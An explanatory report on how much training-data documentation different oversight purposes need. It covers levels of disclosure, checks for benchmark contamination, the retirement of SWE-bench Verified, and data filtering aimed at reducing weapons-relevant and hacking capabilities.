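# How much training data documentation each AI oversight purpose requires

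## Training data and the levels of detail at which it can be described

Training data is all the material a machine-learning model learns from. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, it includes trillions of words of text, mostly from the web, plus the worked examples, human ratings and AI-written material that developers add later. Training data documentation records what this material was, where it came from and what the developer did to it before training. People want this documentation for different purposes, and a document that serves one can be useless for another. Researchers want to check whether a model was trained on the questions later used to test it. Safety auditors look for sources of dangerous knowledge, and people who study discrimination look for the origins of bias. Writers and publishers want to know who used their work and what they are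 owed.

Suppose a novelist wants to know whether Meta trained its Llama models on her book. For the first Llama, from 2023, she can partly answer this. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), which audited the documentation of 41 language model releases, found that Meta's report on Llama 1 named the data sources and gave the share of training drawn from each. One source was Books3, a collection of book texts that had circulated outside Meta, so she can search a copy for her title. If she finds it, Meta very probably trained Llama 1 on her book. Not finding it tells her less, because the novel's text may have been on a web page that Meta also used.

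The reports on later Llama models describe the training data in broader terms or give shares by category, but do not list the sources by name, so a novelist cannot tell from them whether her book was included. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* (Jernite, 2023) notes that Meta cut its description of Llama 2's data to a single paragraph after Books3 had come up in a copyright lawsuit. The novelist could find out from a table with a row for every document, if she knew which row to look for, or from a tool for searching the data.

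### How data gets into a model

Developers train a language model in stages, each with new data. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has published an unusually complete account of these stages, along with the data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, academic PDFs, code and similar material. Midtraining follows, with 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering, and then a shorter stage on long documents. Post-training turns the resulting model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes first, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In many systems, human raters have judged which answer is better.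 In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and receives a reward for good attempts.

The labels for training stages are imprecise. Midtraining, for example, has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), so two developers may define it differently. Each stage usually uses less data than the one before, often by orders of magnitude, but a small dataset used late in training can still affect the model considerably. In September 2026, Ai2 reported that the company Goodfire had used Ai2's open post-training data to trace unwanted model behaviour to individual training examples.

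AI-generated data appears within other training stages rather than in a separate one. For example, at least 48% of the Olmo 3 midtraining mix comes from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic, including quiz questions derived from Reddit and Wikipedia.

Most of the raw web material a developer collects is never used for training. Ai2 started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters for spam, repetition and language cut that pool by 84.6%, to 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication then removed exact copies, which left 12.8 billion, and near-copies, such as the same article under a different header, which left 9.8 billion. A last pass removed repeated passages and brought the total to 9.7 billion, about one in twenty-five of the original pages. Ettinger and colleagues then divided the remaining documents by topic and quality into 480 groups and weighted each one.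 One example weighting they give excludes the bottom 40% by quality and includes the top 5% seven times.

Listing "Common Crawl" as a source doesn't show whether a given page was included or how often the model saw it. To avoid this confusion, Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), in *Sufficiently detailed?*, a proposal for the public summaries that EU law now requires, distinguish a data source, where the material originated, from a dataset, the processed and filtered result. Even "dataset" can be ambiguous. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish the pool of cleaned text, about 9 trillion tokens for pretraining, from the mix, the tokens they used to train the model.

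### Four levels of detail

The first proposals for documenting data date from when datasets were smaller. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets in 2018 to reduce bias and improve the science. Timnit Gebru and colleagues borrowed the idea of datasheets from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet of its characteristics, and Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues followed with data cards in 2022. In each case, the maker of a dataset records details such as its origin, the people it represents, the processing steps and the intended use. DeepMind published datasheets with its Gopher and Chinchilla models, and Winecoff and Bogen (2024) counted 37 proposed methods for documenting AI data, models and systems in *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*. But a single document can describe a corpus of millions or trillions of items only in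 limited detail, as Hugging Face notes. The makers of The Pile, an open text collection, partly addressed this by filling in a separate datasheet for each major component.

At that scale somebody has to decide how finely to describe the data. Four levels cover most of the range:

| Level | Contents | How one novel might appear |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative summary | Broad categories and a size range, with few or no named sources | "Books", among other types of text |
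| Source list | Datasets, websites and suppliers, ideally with the amount from each | The name of a collection that includes it |
| Manifest | One row per document, image or recording, with address, date, source, rights status and fingerprint | A row of its own |
| Content access | The training data itself, open to searching or reading, in public or in a secure setting | The text |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file. Two parties can compare fingerprints to check that they hold the same file without showing it to each other.

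Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is a narrative summary. It gives the amount of text as more than 10 trillion tokens, the highest of three size bands, and lists types of content such as short and long texts, software code and synthetic text. The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the technical report released with those models, describes training data at the same level of detail. In it, Anthropic lists open web material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, and calls the mix proprietary. Developers disclose total size more often than composition. Of the 41 releases that Islam and Zaman audited, 37 met their criterion for data size and only three met the one for composition by subject area.

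Llama 1's report contains a source list. The nearest well-known example of a manifest is LAION, the image collection behind Stable Diffusion, which pairs captions with the web addresses of pictures. Users must download the pictures themselves. A manifest can be large, though still far smaller than the data it lists. One for Olmo 3's deduplicated web pages would have 9.7 billion rows and take up about 1.9 terabytes at 200 bytes per row, compared with 36.5 terabytes for the text itself.

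*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to the content of training data. With membership access, a reader submits a document and learns whether the data includes it. The other two levels are access to a subset of the data and access to all of it.

This working scale has no official standing, and other researchers divide the range differently. Shen and colleagues put all descriptions of data into one main level and all forms of access into another. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) has one grade for models whose developers give only general information and another for models whose developers give a detailed list of sources that outsiders cannot obtain. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) uses separate indicators instead of a scale, one of which is whether an outsider could replicate the data from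 its description. The scale here separates source lists from manifests because so many disputes concern a single work inside a large collection.

### Processing records and lineage

Two other records can accompany a description at any of the four levels. A processing record describes how the developer filtered, deduplicated, weighted and ordered the data, including what it removed. It can be detailed even if the developer keeps the sources secret. By Islam and Zaman's count, Meta's documentation met three processing criteria for Llama 1, none for Llama 2 and three again for Llama 3.1. Over the same releases, its score for explaining how Meta acquired the data fell from two to one to zero.

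A useful entry in a processing record can be short. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) reports that deduplication removed 11.6% of tokens. To keep out test questions, it describes dropping any document that shares a 13-gram (a run of thirteen consecutive units of text) with a benchmark item, which removed 2.3 million documents. Some records also need dates, because the data mixture can change during training. The mixture for the open model *Apertus* (2025) was updated during training to bring in newer quality filters.

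*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) documents a model's training data about as fully as anyone can. The corpus manifests and a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, determine the exact order in which the model was trained on its data. The data and code are also public, so an outsider can rerun a single training step on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit. Typical documentation is far less complete. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found full documentation of data curation for 7 of 39 models.

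Lineage is the chain linking a piece of data to the earlier data or AI model it came from. If the training data excludes the novel but includes a plot summary written by another model that learned from it, the manifest would list the summary as a recent synthetic document. Only lineage could trace the summary back towards the novel, and only if the other model also had decent records. Fine-tuned models have the same problem because, as *MÖVE* observes, they may keep the base model's abilities without its documentation. Annotators for *Economies of Open Intelligence* were told to judge a derived model only on its added data, so even good documentation of the base model did not count in its favour.

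### When a document is sufficient

How much detail about training data is enough depends on what the reader wants to know. A document is sufficient for a question if its text would differ depending on the answer.

In symbols, let D(x) be the document that a truthful developer would write, in a given format, about training data x, and let Q(x) be the correct answer to the question. D is sufficient for Q if D(x) ≠ D(y) whenever Q(x) ≠ Q(y). If two datasets with different answers would produce the same document, a reader cannot determine the answer from that document.

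Two hypothetical models, Alder and Birch, have identical published narrative summaries of their training data. Each summary lists more than 10 trillion tokens of web text, books, code and synthetic text, filtered for quality. Alder's training data includes all 1,000 questions from a well-known mathematics test, with the answers, while Birch's includes none. At 100 tokens per question, the test takes up 100,000 tokens, at most one part in a hundred million of the data. That is too little to change the size band or the categories listed, so both summaries are accurate, but neither helps a reader decide whether to believe Alder's score on the test.

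More detail helps, but some levels of detail help more than others. The two source lists differ if Alder's developer added the test as a separate dataset, but they are identical if the questions came from a web crawl that both developers used. Alder's manifest has a row for the page containing the questions, which a reader can find by its address, or by its fingerprint if the copy is exact (changing one character changes the fingerprint). Searching the content finds the questions directly. Birch's processing record might also help, by showing that its developer checked for this test and removed what it found.

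Actual training mixes can be harder to describe than Alder's. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports midtraining on the practice questions that come with several benchmarks, including GSM8K and MATH, after removing documents that overlapped with the test questions. "Mathematics data" is a fair description of that mix, but it would be equally fair if the overlapping documents had been left in.

The summary that Alder and Birch share is adequate for other questions. It establishes, for example, that both developers used synthetic text. A description's usefulness also depends on what the reader already knows. "Books3" helps the novelist because she can obtain Books3, while "a licensed collection of books" would not help her. Shen and colleagues identify the least disclosure that would serve each of a range of policy goals, and these requirements can differ widely even among goals that concern personal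 information. Consumers who want to avoid products trained on personal data need only a description of the dataset. A person who wants to know whether her own name and likeness were included needs membership access, which no policy they examined requires.

### Who gets to read it

Winecoff and Bogen distinguish documentation from transparency because a company can write thorough documentation and show it to nobody. Four kinds of reader matter most for oversight: the public, regulators, accredited auditors and courts. The public includes the novelist, journalists and the developer's competitors. Regulators can demand material that the public never sees. Accredited auditors are outside specialists with official approval to examine confidential records, and courts can order a party to a lawsuit to hand over such records.

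How detailed a description is and who can see it are separate choices. LAION's near-manifest is open to everyone. For ROOTS, the text collection used to train the language model BLOOM, the public can use a search tool that returns snippets with potentially sensitive information blacked out, while the full text is available on request for specific research needs. Warso and colleagues explain that the EU AI Act requires developers to give the AI Office information on their datasets if it asks, and to publish a summary for the public.

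Detailed documentation is of little use to readers who can't interpret it or don't need it. Winecoff and Bogen cite a study in which a significant proportion of non-technical practitioners failed to identify a model's basic purpose even with its documentation in front of them. A manifest with nine billion rows would not have helped them. A novelist who wants to know whether her book is in the training data needs only a yes-or-no lookup. An auditor could keep the manifest, but Shen and colleagues point out that somebody must have access to the actual data to verify the lookup's answers.

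Court cases tend to come late, sometimes years after training, when the developer may have already discarded the records. In *AI System Documentation* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) agreed that developers should keep documentation while a system is in development and in use, and for some years afterwards. The law firm DLA Piper had suggested three years, while a group of music industry bodies wanted at least seven.

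## Checking whether test questions were in the training data

Developers compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. When a model has trained on the questions, as Alder did, its score partly measures memory. Researchers call this contamination. OpenAI reported a state-of-the-art result for GPT-4 on programming problems from the contest site Codeforces and said there was no contamination. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes a later check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference, even with so few problems, though the newer ones may have been harder. Only OpenAI could search the training data to find out whether the older problems were in it.

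### Splitting the score

Someone who has the training data can check a benchmark in five steps:

1. Fix the exact version of the benchmark.
2. Search the training text from every stage for word sequences that also occur in the questions.
3. Look for paraphrases and translations of the questions.
4. Mark each question as overlapping or clean.
5. Report the model's score on each part.

The test's version matters because developers often run slightly different sets of questions under the same name. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* reports that Epoch runs 484 of the programming benchmark's 500 tasks, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5.

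Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and the search finds that 100 of them overlap with the training data. The model gets 90 of those right, and 280 of the other 400.

| Part | Questions | Correct | Score | Sampling error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 100 | 90 | 90% | ±5.9 points |
| Clean | 400 | 280 | 70% | ±4.5 points |
| Whole benchmark | 500 | 370 | 74% | ±3.8 points |

Without the check, the developer reports 74%. The score on clean questions is 70%, but it is less precise because only 400 questions are clean. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), here √(0.7 × 0.3/400), or 2.3 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. With only 50 clean questions, the margin would be nearly 13 points, too wide to separate most competing models.

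The 20-point gap between the two parts has a margin of about 7 points, so chance probably doesn't explain it. Memorization might, but the overlapping questions may also be easier, since people copy standard exercises from site to site more than obscure ones. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have a reworded copy in Olmo 3's training data. One way to tell is to give the same 500 questions to a model that never trained on any of them. If that model also does 20 points better on the 100 overlapping questions, those questions are easier.

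With a small model, researchers can also retrain without the overlapping data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes removing the 0.13% of rows in a 630-million-row corpus that shared a 13-gram with a benchmark, then training a 1.34-billion-parameter model from scratch on the rest. The new data-selection method under study still produced an improvement, so contamination had not caused it. Nobody is likely to retrain a frontier model for this purpose.

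### Matching word sequences

Since OpenAI's GPT-3 paper in 2020, a common rule for matching n-grams (runs of n words, tokens or characters) has been to flag a question if any of its 13-grams appears in the training text.

The question "A train leaves Leeds at 9:15 and travels 84 miles at 56 miles per hour. When does it arrive?" has nineteen words. It contains seven 13-grams, one starting at each of the first seven words. If a web page has the same question with York in place of Leeds, three of the seven still match. If the page has 90 miles in place of 84, none match, because all seven include that number. With 8-grams, four out of twelve would still match after the change to 90.

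Searching for shorter sequences finds more edited copies, but it also finds ordinary phrases. Even thirteen words can be too few. Zhang and colleagues give an example from the LSAT, the American law school admission test: "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of the". Many different questions begin with those fourteen words, so a match shows that the training data probably contains LSAT-style questions, but it doesn't show which ones.

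In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) cut each test question into overlapping 50-character pieces, starting a new piece at every word, and computed the share of pieces that occur anywhere in the corpus. They called a question clean if the share was below 20%, dirty if it was at least 80%, and suspicious in between. On the same scale, the York version of the train question would be suspicious, because three of its seven sequences match.

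Whoever runs the search must also decide which differences to ignore. Most pipelines first normalise the text, for example by removing differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing. Xu and colleagues searched the raw text, so a single changed capital letter could prevent a match.

The result also depends on which part of a test item is searched for. SQuAD, a reading test, asks questions about Wikipedia passages, and Xu and colleagues searched for the passages. They found 40.1% of a SQuAD sample in one corpus, the highest figure in their study, but a match may mean only that the corpus includes Wikipedia. Similarly, *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that about 10% of the examples in its translation tests overlapped with the training data, but most of these matched only the source sentence or only the translation, so the match didn't show the model which translation went with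 which source.

Because a checker's results depend on these settings, some teams test the checker itself. *OpenThoughts* (2025) planted 3,092 copied and altered test questions in a dataset, and its matcher missed 12. The matcher had been tuned on these planted questions, so it may do worse on other kinds of rewording. Ettinger and colleagues report that the first version of Olmo 3's decontamination tool failed to remove overlaps with SQuAD because of a preprocessing fault. They later made the tool match questions, answers and passages separately.

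### Rewording and translation

Exact matching fails when someone has rewritten the question, and in code, renaming the variables is enough to make it fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested an exact-match search tool on code with renamed variables and found that it did well on fragments of seven tokens but poorly on those longer than fifteen. Longer fragments contain more renamed variables, which break the match into short pieces that many other documents share.

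Spiesberger and colleagues looked for what they call semantic duplicates, training items that are worded differently from a test item but could still teach a model to solve it. They searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total. An embedding model turned each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. For each test question, they retrieved the passages with the most similar lists, and a language model judged whether each was a duplicate.

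The search found at least one duplicate for 76% of the Codeforces problems and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Each problem had a hundred candidates from each of five datasets, so even a low rate of false alarms could produce a false duplicate for nearly every problem. To guard against this, a stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs. The MBPP result is plausible in any case, since one of its exercises is to compute the volume of a sphere, which a large collection of code is bound to contain.

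Standard filters caught few of these duplicates. OpenAI's 13-gram rule from GPT-3 would have caught 6.1% of the Codeforces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs, and no single method caught more than 6.5%. In 63% of the Codeforces pairs, the two problems had different statements but the same algorithm.

Text matching can also miss test questions that have been translated. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training corpus machine-translated into 36 languages, warns that questions missed this way can still raise scores. Developers who train on translations therefore need to search in each language. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports such a search for a corpus that also contained the English originals of its questions, and compared the English half with the English tests.

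Training on reworded test questions can also raise a model's score on questions it has not seen. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on that half, and by about as much on the unseen half. In a more realistic test, they took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with reworded mysteries, four for each original in one half. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained without the reworded mysteries. That proportion may be too high for MuSR, since they estimated it from MBPP, whose exercises are far more common, and found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Still, the 70% in the worked example could be an overestimate even if none of the 400 questions is in the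 training data.

Whether overlap between test questions and training data counts as contamination depends on what the score is meant to show. Practice on similar questions matters little if a buyer wants to know whether a model can write short Python functions, but it matters a great deal if the developer presents the score as evidence of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Zhang and colleagues prefer the term "train-test overlap" partly because overlap isn't always a fault. A useful report would count exact and reworded copies separately and let readers decide whether the overlap is a problem. Spiesberger and colleagues also suggest reporting a second benchmark from the same field, because a gain on only one of the two is a warning sign.

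### What names, sizes and dates can settle

Disclosing a source list would take much less work, but Xu and colleagues' results show why it usually isn't enough. The table gives the percentage of questions they classed as dirty in four text collections. The Pile runs to 2020 and DCLM-baseline, a filtered selection of web pages, to 2022. The last two columns cover Common Crawl collections from early 2025.

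| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | CC-2025-05 | CC-2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

Two Common Crawl crawls from early 2025 differ by a factor of twelve in their overlap with SQuAD. A source list could accurately record either one as "Common Crawl, 2025", so readers couldn't tell from the entry which crawl was used. The developer's filtering then changes the overlap again.

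A dataset's name can mislead even the people who assemble the training data. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* checked its other training sources for test questions but skipped one collection of logic problems, which it assumed was used only for testing. Part of the training data came from that collection, and 175 of the 450 logic questions overlapped with it. Removing them changed the scores of individual model versions by 0.7 to 22.2 points.

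Size ranges help even less, as Alder and Birch's shared summary showed. *FLUX* (2026) searched about 62 million documents for test material from nine benchmarks and found it in 243, roughly four in a million.

Dates can sometimes show that test questions were not in the training data. The AIME 2024 contest took place after The Pile and DCLM-baseline were complete, so neither could contain its questions, and the search found none. If a developer stopped collecting data in 2023, readers can rule out contamination from a 2024 exam without seeing any of the data. The date must cover every training stage, including worked examples bought or generated in the last weeks. The questions must also be new. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new test may reuse old material, such as Wikipedia articles.

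The protection is also temporary. By January 2025, three of the thirty AIME questions were in Common Crawl. Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, regularly add new questions to address this, but that costs money and makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

### Searching trillions of words

Reading tens of terabytes for every test question would take too long, so researchers build an index first. One kind, the suffix array, lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, a program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. With 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps.

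The drawback is storage, since the original infini-gram uses a suffix array that needs about six times as much space as the text. Xu and colleagues reduced this with infini-gram mini, which keeps a compressed, rearranged copy of the text and only every 32nd entry of the array, and works out the missing entries when it needs them. Its index is 44% of the size of the text. They indexed 45.6 terabytes in about 50 days on one 128-processor machine, and estimated that 75 such machines would have taken 19 hours. Counting how often a short phrase appears takes under half a second, and counting a 1,000-character passage takes up to 25 seconds.

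*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches in the other direction, from a model's answer back to its training data. It covers all the training stages of Ai2's earlier model OLMo 2, a total of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, and takes 4.46 seconds on average to trace an answer of about 450 tokens. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. For instance, when the model solved a problem from AIME 2024, the tool found one line of its working word for word in the training data. That line calculated the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, a calculation that appears in many exercises, so the match isn't evidence that the model had seen the contest problem.

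At infini-gram mini's rate, indexing the 36.5 terabytes of deduplicated web pages behind Olmo 3 would take about 40 machine-days. Searching for paraphrases takes much more computing. Spiesberger and colleagues needed two days on eight H100 chips, which are high-end AI processors, to embed 260 gigabytes. At that rate, embedding 36.5 terabytes would take about 2,250 chip-days, not counting the time needed to judge the matches. A developer with a thousand chips could finish the embedding in just over two days. Few university groups could do the same, so sampling is a reasonable compromise for the rest.

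### The least that somebody must see

Whoever runs the check needs content access, because the other records don't show whether a page contains a test question. A manifest lists pages, but the person checking doesn't know which pages to look for. Xu and colleagues found test questions in blog posts, research papers that quoted them as examples, and quizzes that borrowed from the benchmark. Fingerprints don't help either, because a page's fingerprint is unrelated to the fingerprint of a question quoted on it.

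A developer may state in a processing record that it removed test questions, but the removal may have failed. Spiesberger and colleagues found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which Ai2 reported results. Ai2 had run its decontamination tool on the midtraining data. Outsiders could find the copies only because Ai2 publishes its data. Ai2 has since corrected the error. Spiesberger and colleagues note that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated, because nobody can inspect the data of most of its competitors.

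Someone reading a benchmark score needs much less information than the party searching the training data. A table with one row per benchmark is enough if it gives the benchmark's version, the number of overlapping questions, the separate scores on overlapping and other questions, the matching rule and the training stages searched. It meets the test for a sufficient document because Alder's table would differ from Birch's. Publishing the training text would let others check the answer but would add nothing to it. This purpose therefore requires at least content access for one party and a short public table for everyone else.

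The developer can run the check, since it already has the data and need not disclose any of it, but readers must then trust its table. Tests that use only a model's behaviour, such as membership inference, are at best a rough check on the table. An outside auditor would be more credible than the developer. A lookup service that returned only the number of matches for a phrase would let outsiders run the exact-match part of the check without reading the data, but it would not find paraphrases.

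Private benchmarks are harder to check because their owners keep the questions secret to prevent contamination. Either the owner has to give the questions to the developer, or the developer has to give the owner or a third party access to the training data. Hugging Face points out that overlap needs checking for each new evaluation, so the developer has to keep the data, or at least a searchable index of it, for as long as people keep testing the model.

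### What developers publish

Few developers publish anything like this table. Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. Four models had open training data. For another five (GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Writer's Palmyra and Apple's models), the developer had published overlap figures or described filtering out the test questions. The other 21 met none of these conditions. Zhang and colleagues did not judge whether a developer's method was any good, and three of the nine developers qualified only after the researchers contacted them. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest in an attempt to get developers to use a common protocol, but it was not widely adopted.

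There is little sign of improvement since then. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in December 2025, still lists the reporting of train-test overlap among the industry's weak points. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the methods described in nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method that developers named was a form of text matching, using n-grams of 10 to 20 units. Google mentioned a semantic check for Gemini 2.5 but gave no details. Newer releases tended to refer to older ones or omit the subject. A description of the method, such as a search for 13-grams, also doesn't tell readers how many test questions overlapped with the training data or what the model scored on the rest.

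Some developers now also examine the model's answers. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged that some test material gets through its filters. Anthropic had a Claude model compare each of Mythos Preview's programming solutions with the official one and rate how likely Mythos Preview was to have memorised it.

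Smaller projects sometimes publish counts of the documents that overlap with test questions. The *FLUX* table gives a count for each benchmark, including 117 documents with material from MMLU and one each for two other tests. These documents were removed before training, so the table implies that no overlap remained, at least of the kind that n-gram matching detects. If a model had been trained on them, the counts would not be enough to show how much of each test was in its training data, because one document can contain a single question or the whole test.

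### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies automated tests. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after engineers screened out faulty tasks from an earlier benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, contamination and faulty tests.

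To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models over up to 15 turns per task, trying to get them to recall details they should not have known. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced the bug report and the official fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave an exact fix after a short hint. This is strong evidence that all three had trained on some of the tasks. But OpenAI gives examples and no count, so readers can't tell how many tasks were affected or how much this raised scores. OpenAI could have searched its own training data for the 500 fixes, but it reports no such search.

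Xu and colleagues found only one of the 500 tasks in each of two Common Crawl collections from 2025. Searching these web collections alone would have given false reassurance, because the bug reports and fixes are in public code repositories, which many developers collect separately.

The second reason, faulty tasks, makes the scores even harder to interpret. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its older models, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests, for example, required a function name that the bug report never mentioned. Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had previously estimated. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If a model can pass those tasks only by luck or memory, scores achieved without either should level off at about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%.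 GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one, its reasoning included details from the project's later release notes.

Overlap tables from each developer would have shown how many tasks were affected, and might have appeared well before 2026. Even with them, the benchmark might not have remained usable. All 500 tasks come from public repositories, so the clean part could have been too small to give a precise score, and the faulty tests would have remained. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of recall. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken too.

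## Auditing a model for dangerous capabilities

Some of the text used to train language models could help a person do serious harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. An auditor may want to know whether a model could have learned such material, whether the developer's filter removed it, or whether something harmful entered through data that another AI model produced, and would need different records to answer each question.

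A source list can often show that a model could have learned dangerous material. If the list includes a large archive of virology papers, the model has almost certainly trained on text about viruses. Showing that a model could not have learned the material is much harder and requires content access, because the same facts can appear in news articles, lecture transcripts and exam questions. To judge a filter, an auditor needs a processing record with measured error rates, and samples of what the filter kept and removed. If another model produced some of the data, the auditor needs that data's lineage.

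Testing a finished model is a better way to learn what it can do than reading any document. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) before the model's weights were released. K3 was well behind the leading US models at hacking but ahead of models with public weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be because Moonshot trained K3 partly on the output of other models, but that is a guess that hacking tests can't confirm or rule out.

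Testing also covers skills that no document in the training data teaches directly. Language models can combine scattered facts into knowledge that none of their sources contains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous skills can emerge this way from harmless data that a filter has approved. But a model's poor performance on a test is weak evidence that it lacks a skill, since a more determined tester might have drawn it out. This matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can download and retrain them and they can't be recalled.

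### What filtering achieved

To measure the effect of a filter, researchers train models that are identical except for their data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for biology relevant to weapons, using models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. The filter first flagged documents containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The strict version discarded all of these. The mild version passed them to a classifier, a small model that gives each document a score, and discarded only those that scored above a threshold.

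The models were tested on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions whose answers are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous knowledge. In a harder version, the model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives.

| Filter in pretraining, then midtraining | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, answers judged separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
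| Strict, then strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict, then mild | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Mild, then mild | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | |

On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing, and their general knowledge hardly changed. They still beat chance when they could compare the answers, perhaps because some wrong answers look implausible. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio. The multiple-choice results in the table already exclude 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question.

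The effect also lasted when O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

The unfiltered model and the filtered ones were all trained on data from the same named datasets, so their source lists would be the same. An auditor with only that list couldn't tell which models had more knowledge of dangerous biology.

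At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) got a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* by removing material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. In a medium-sized model, accuracy on questions about harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on other tests. They call this a 33% reduction because guessing scores 25%, and the 2.9-point fall is a third of the original 8.7-point margin above chance.

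### What filtering did not prevent

Hacking is harder to filter out than weapons biology because attackers use much of the same knowledge as ordinary programmers. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and reinforcement-learning tasks of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, but kept general coding skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives results from Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with the cyber-related data included solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81%, and the older K3 33.3%. The new training therefore added 57 points to K3's score with that data and nearly 48 without it.

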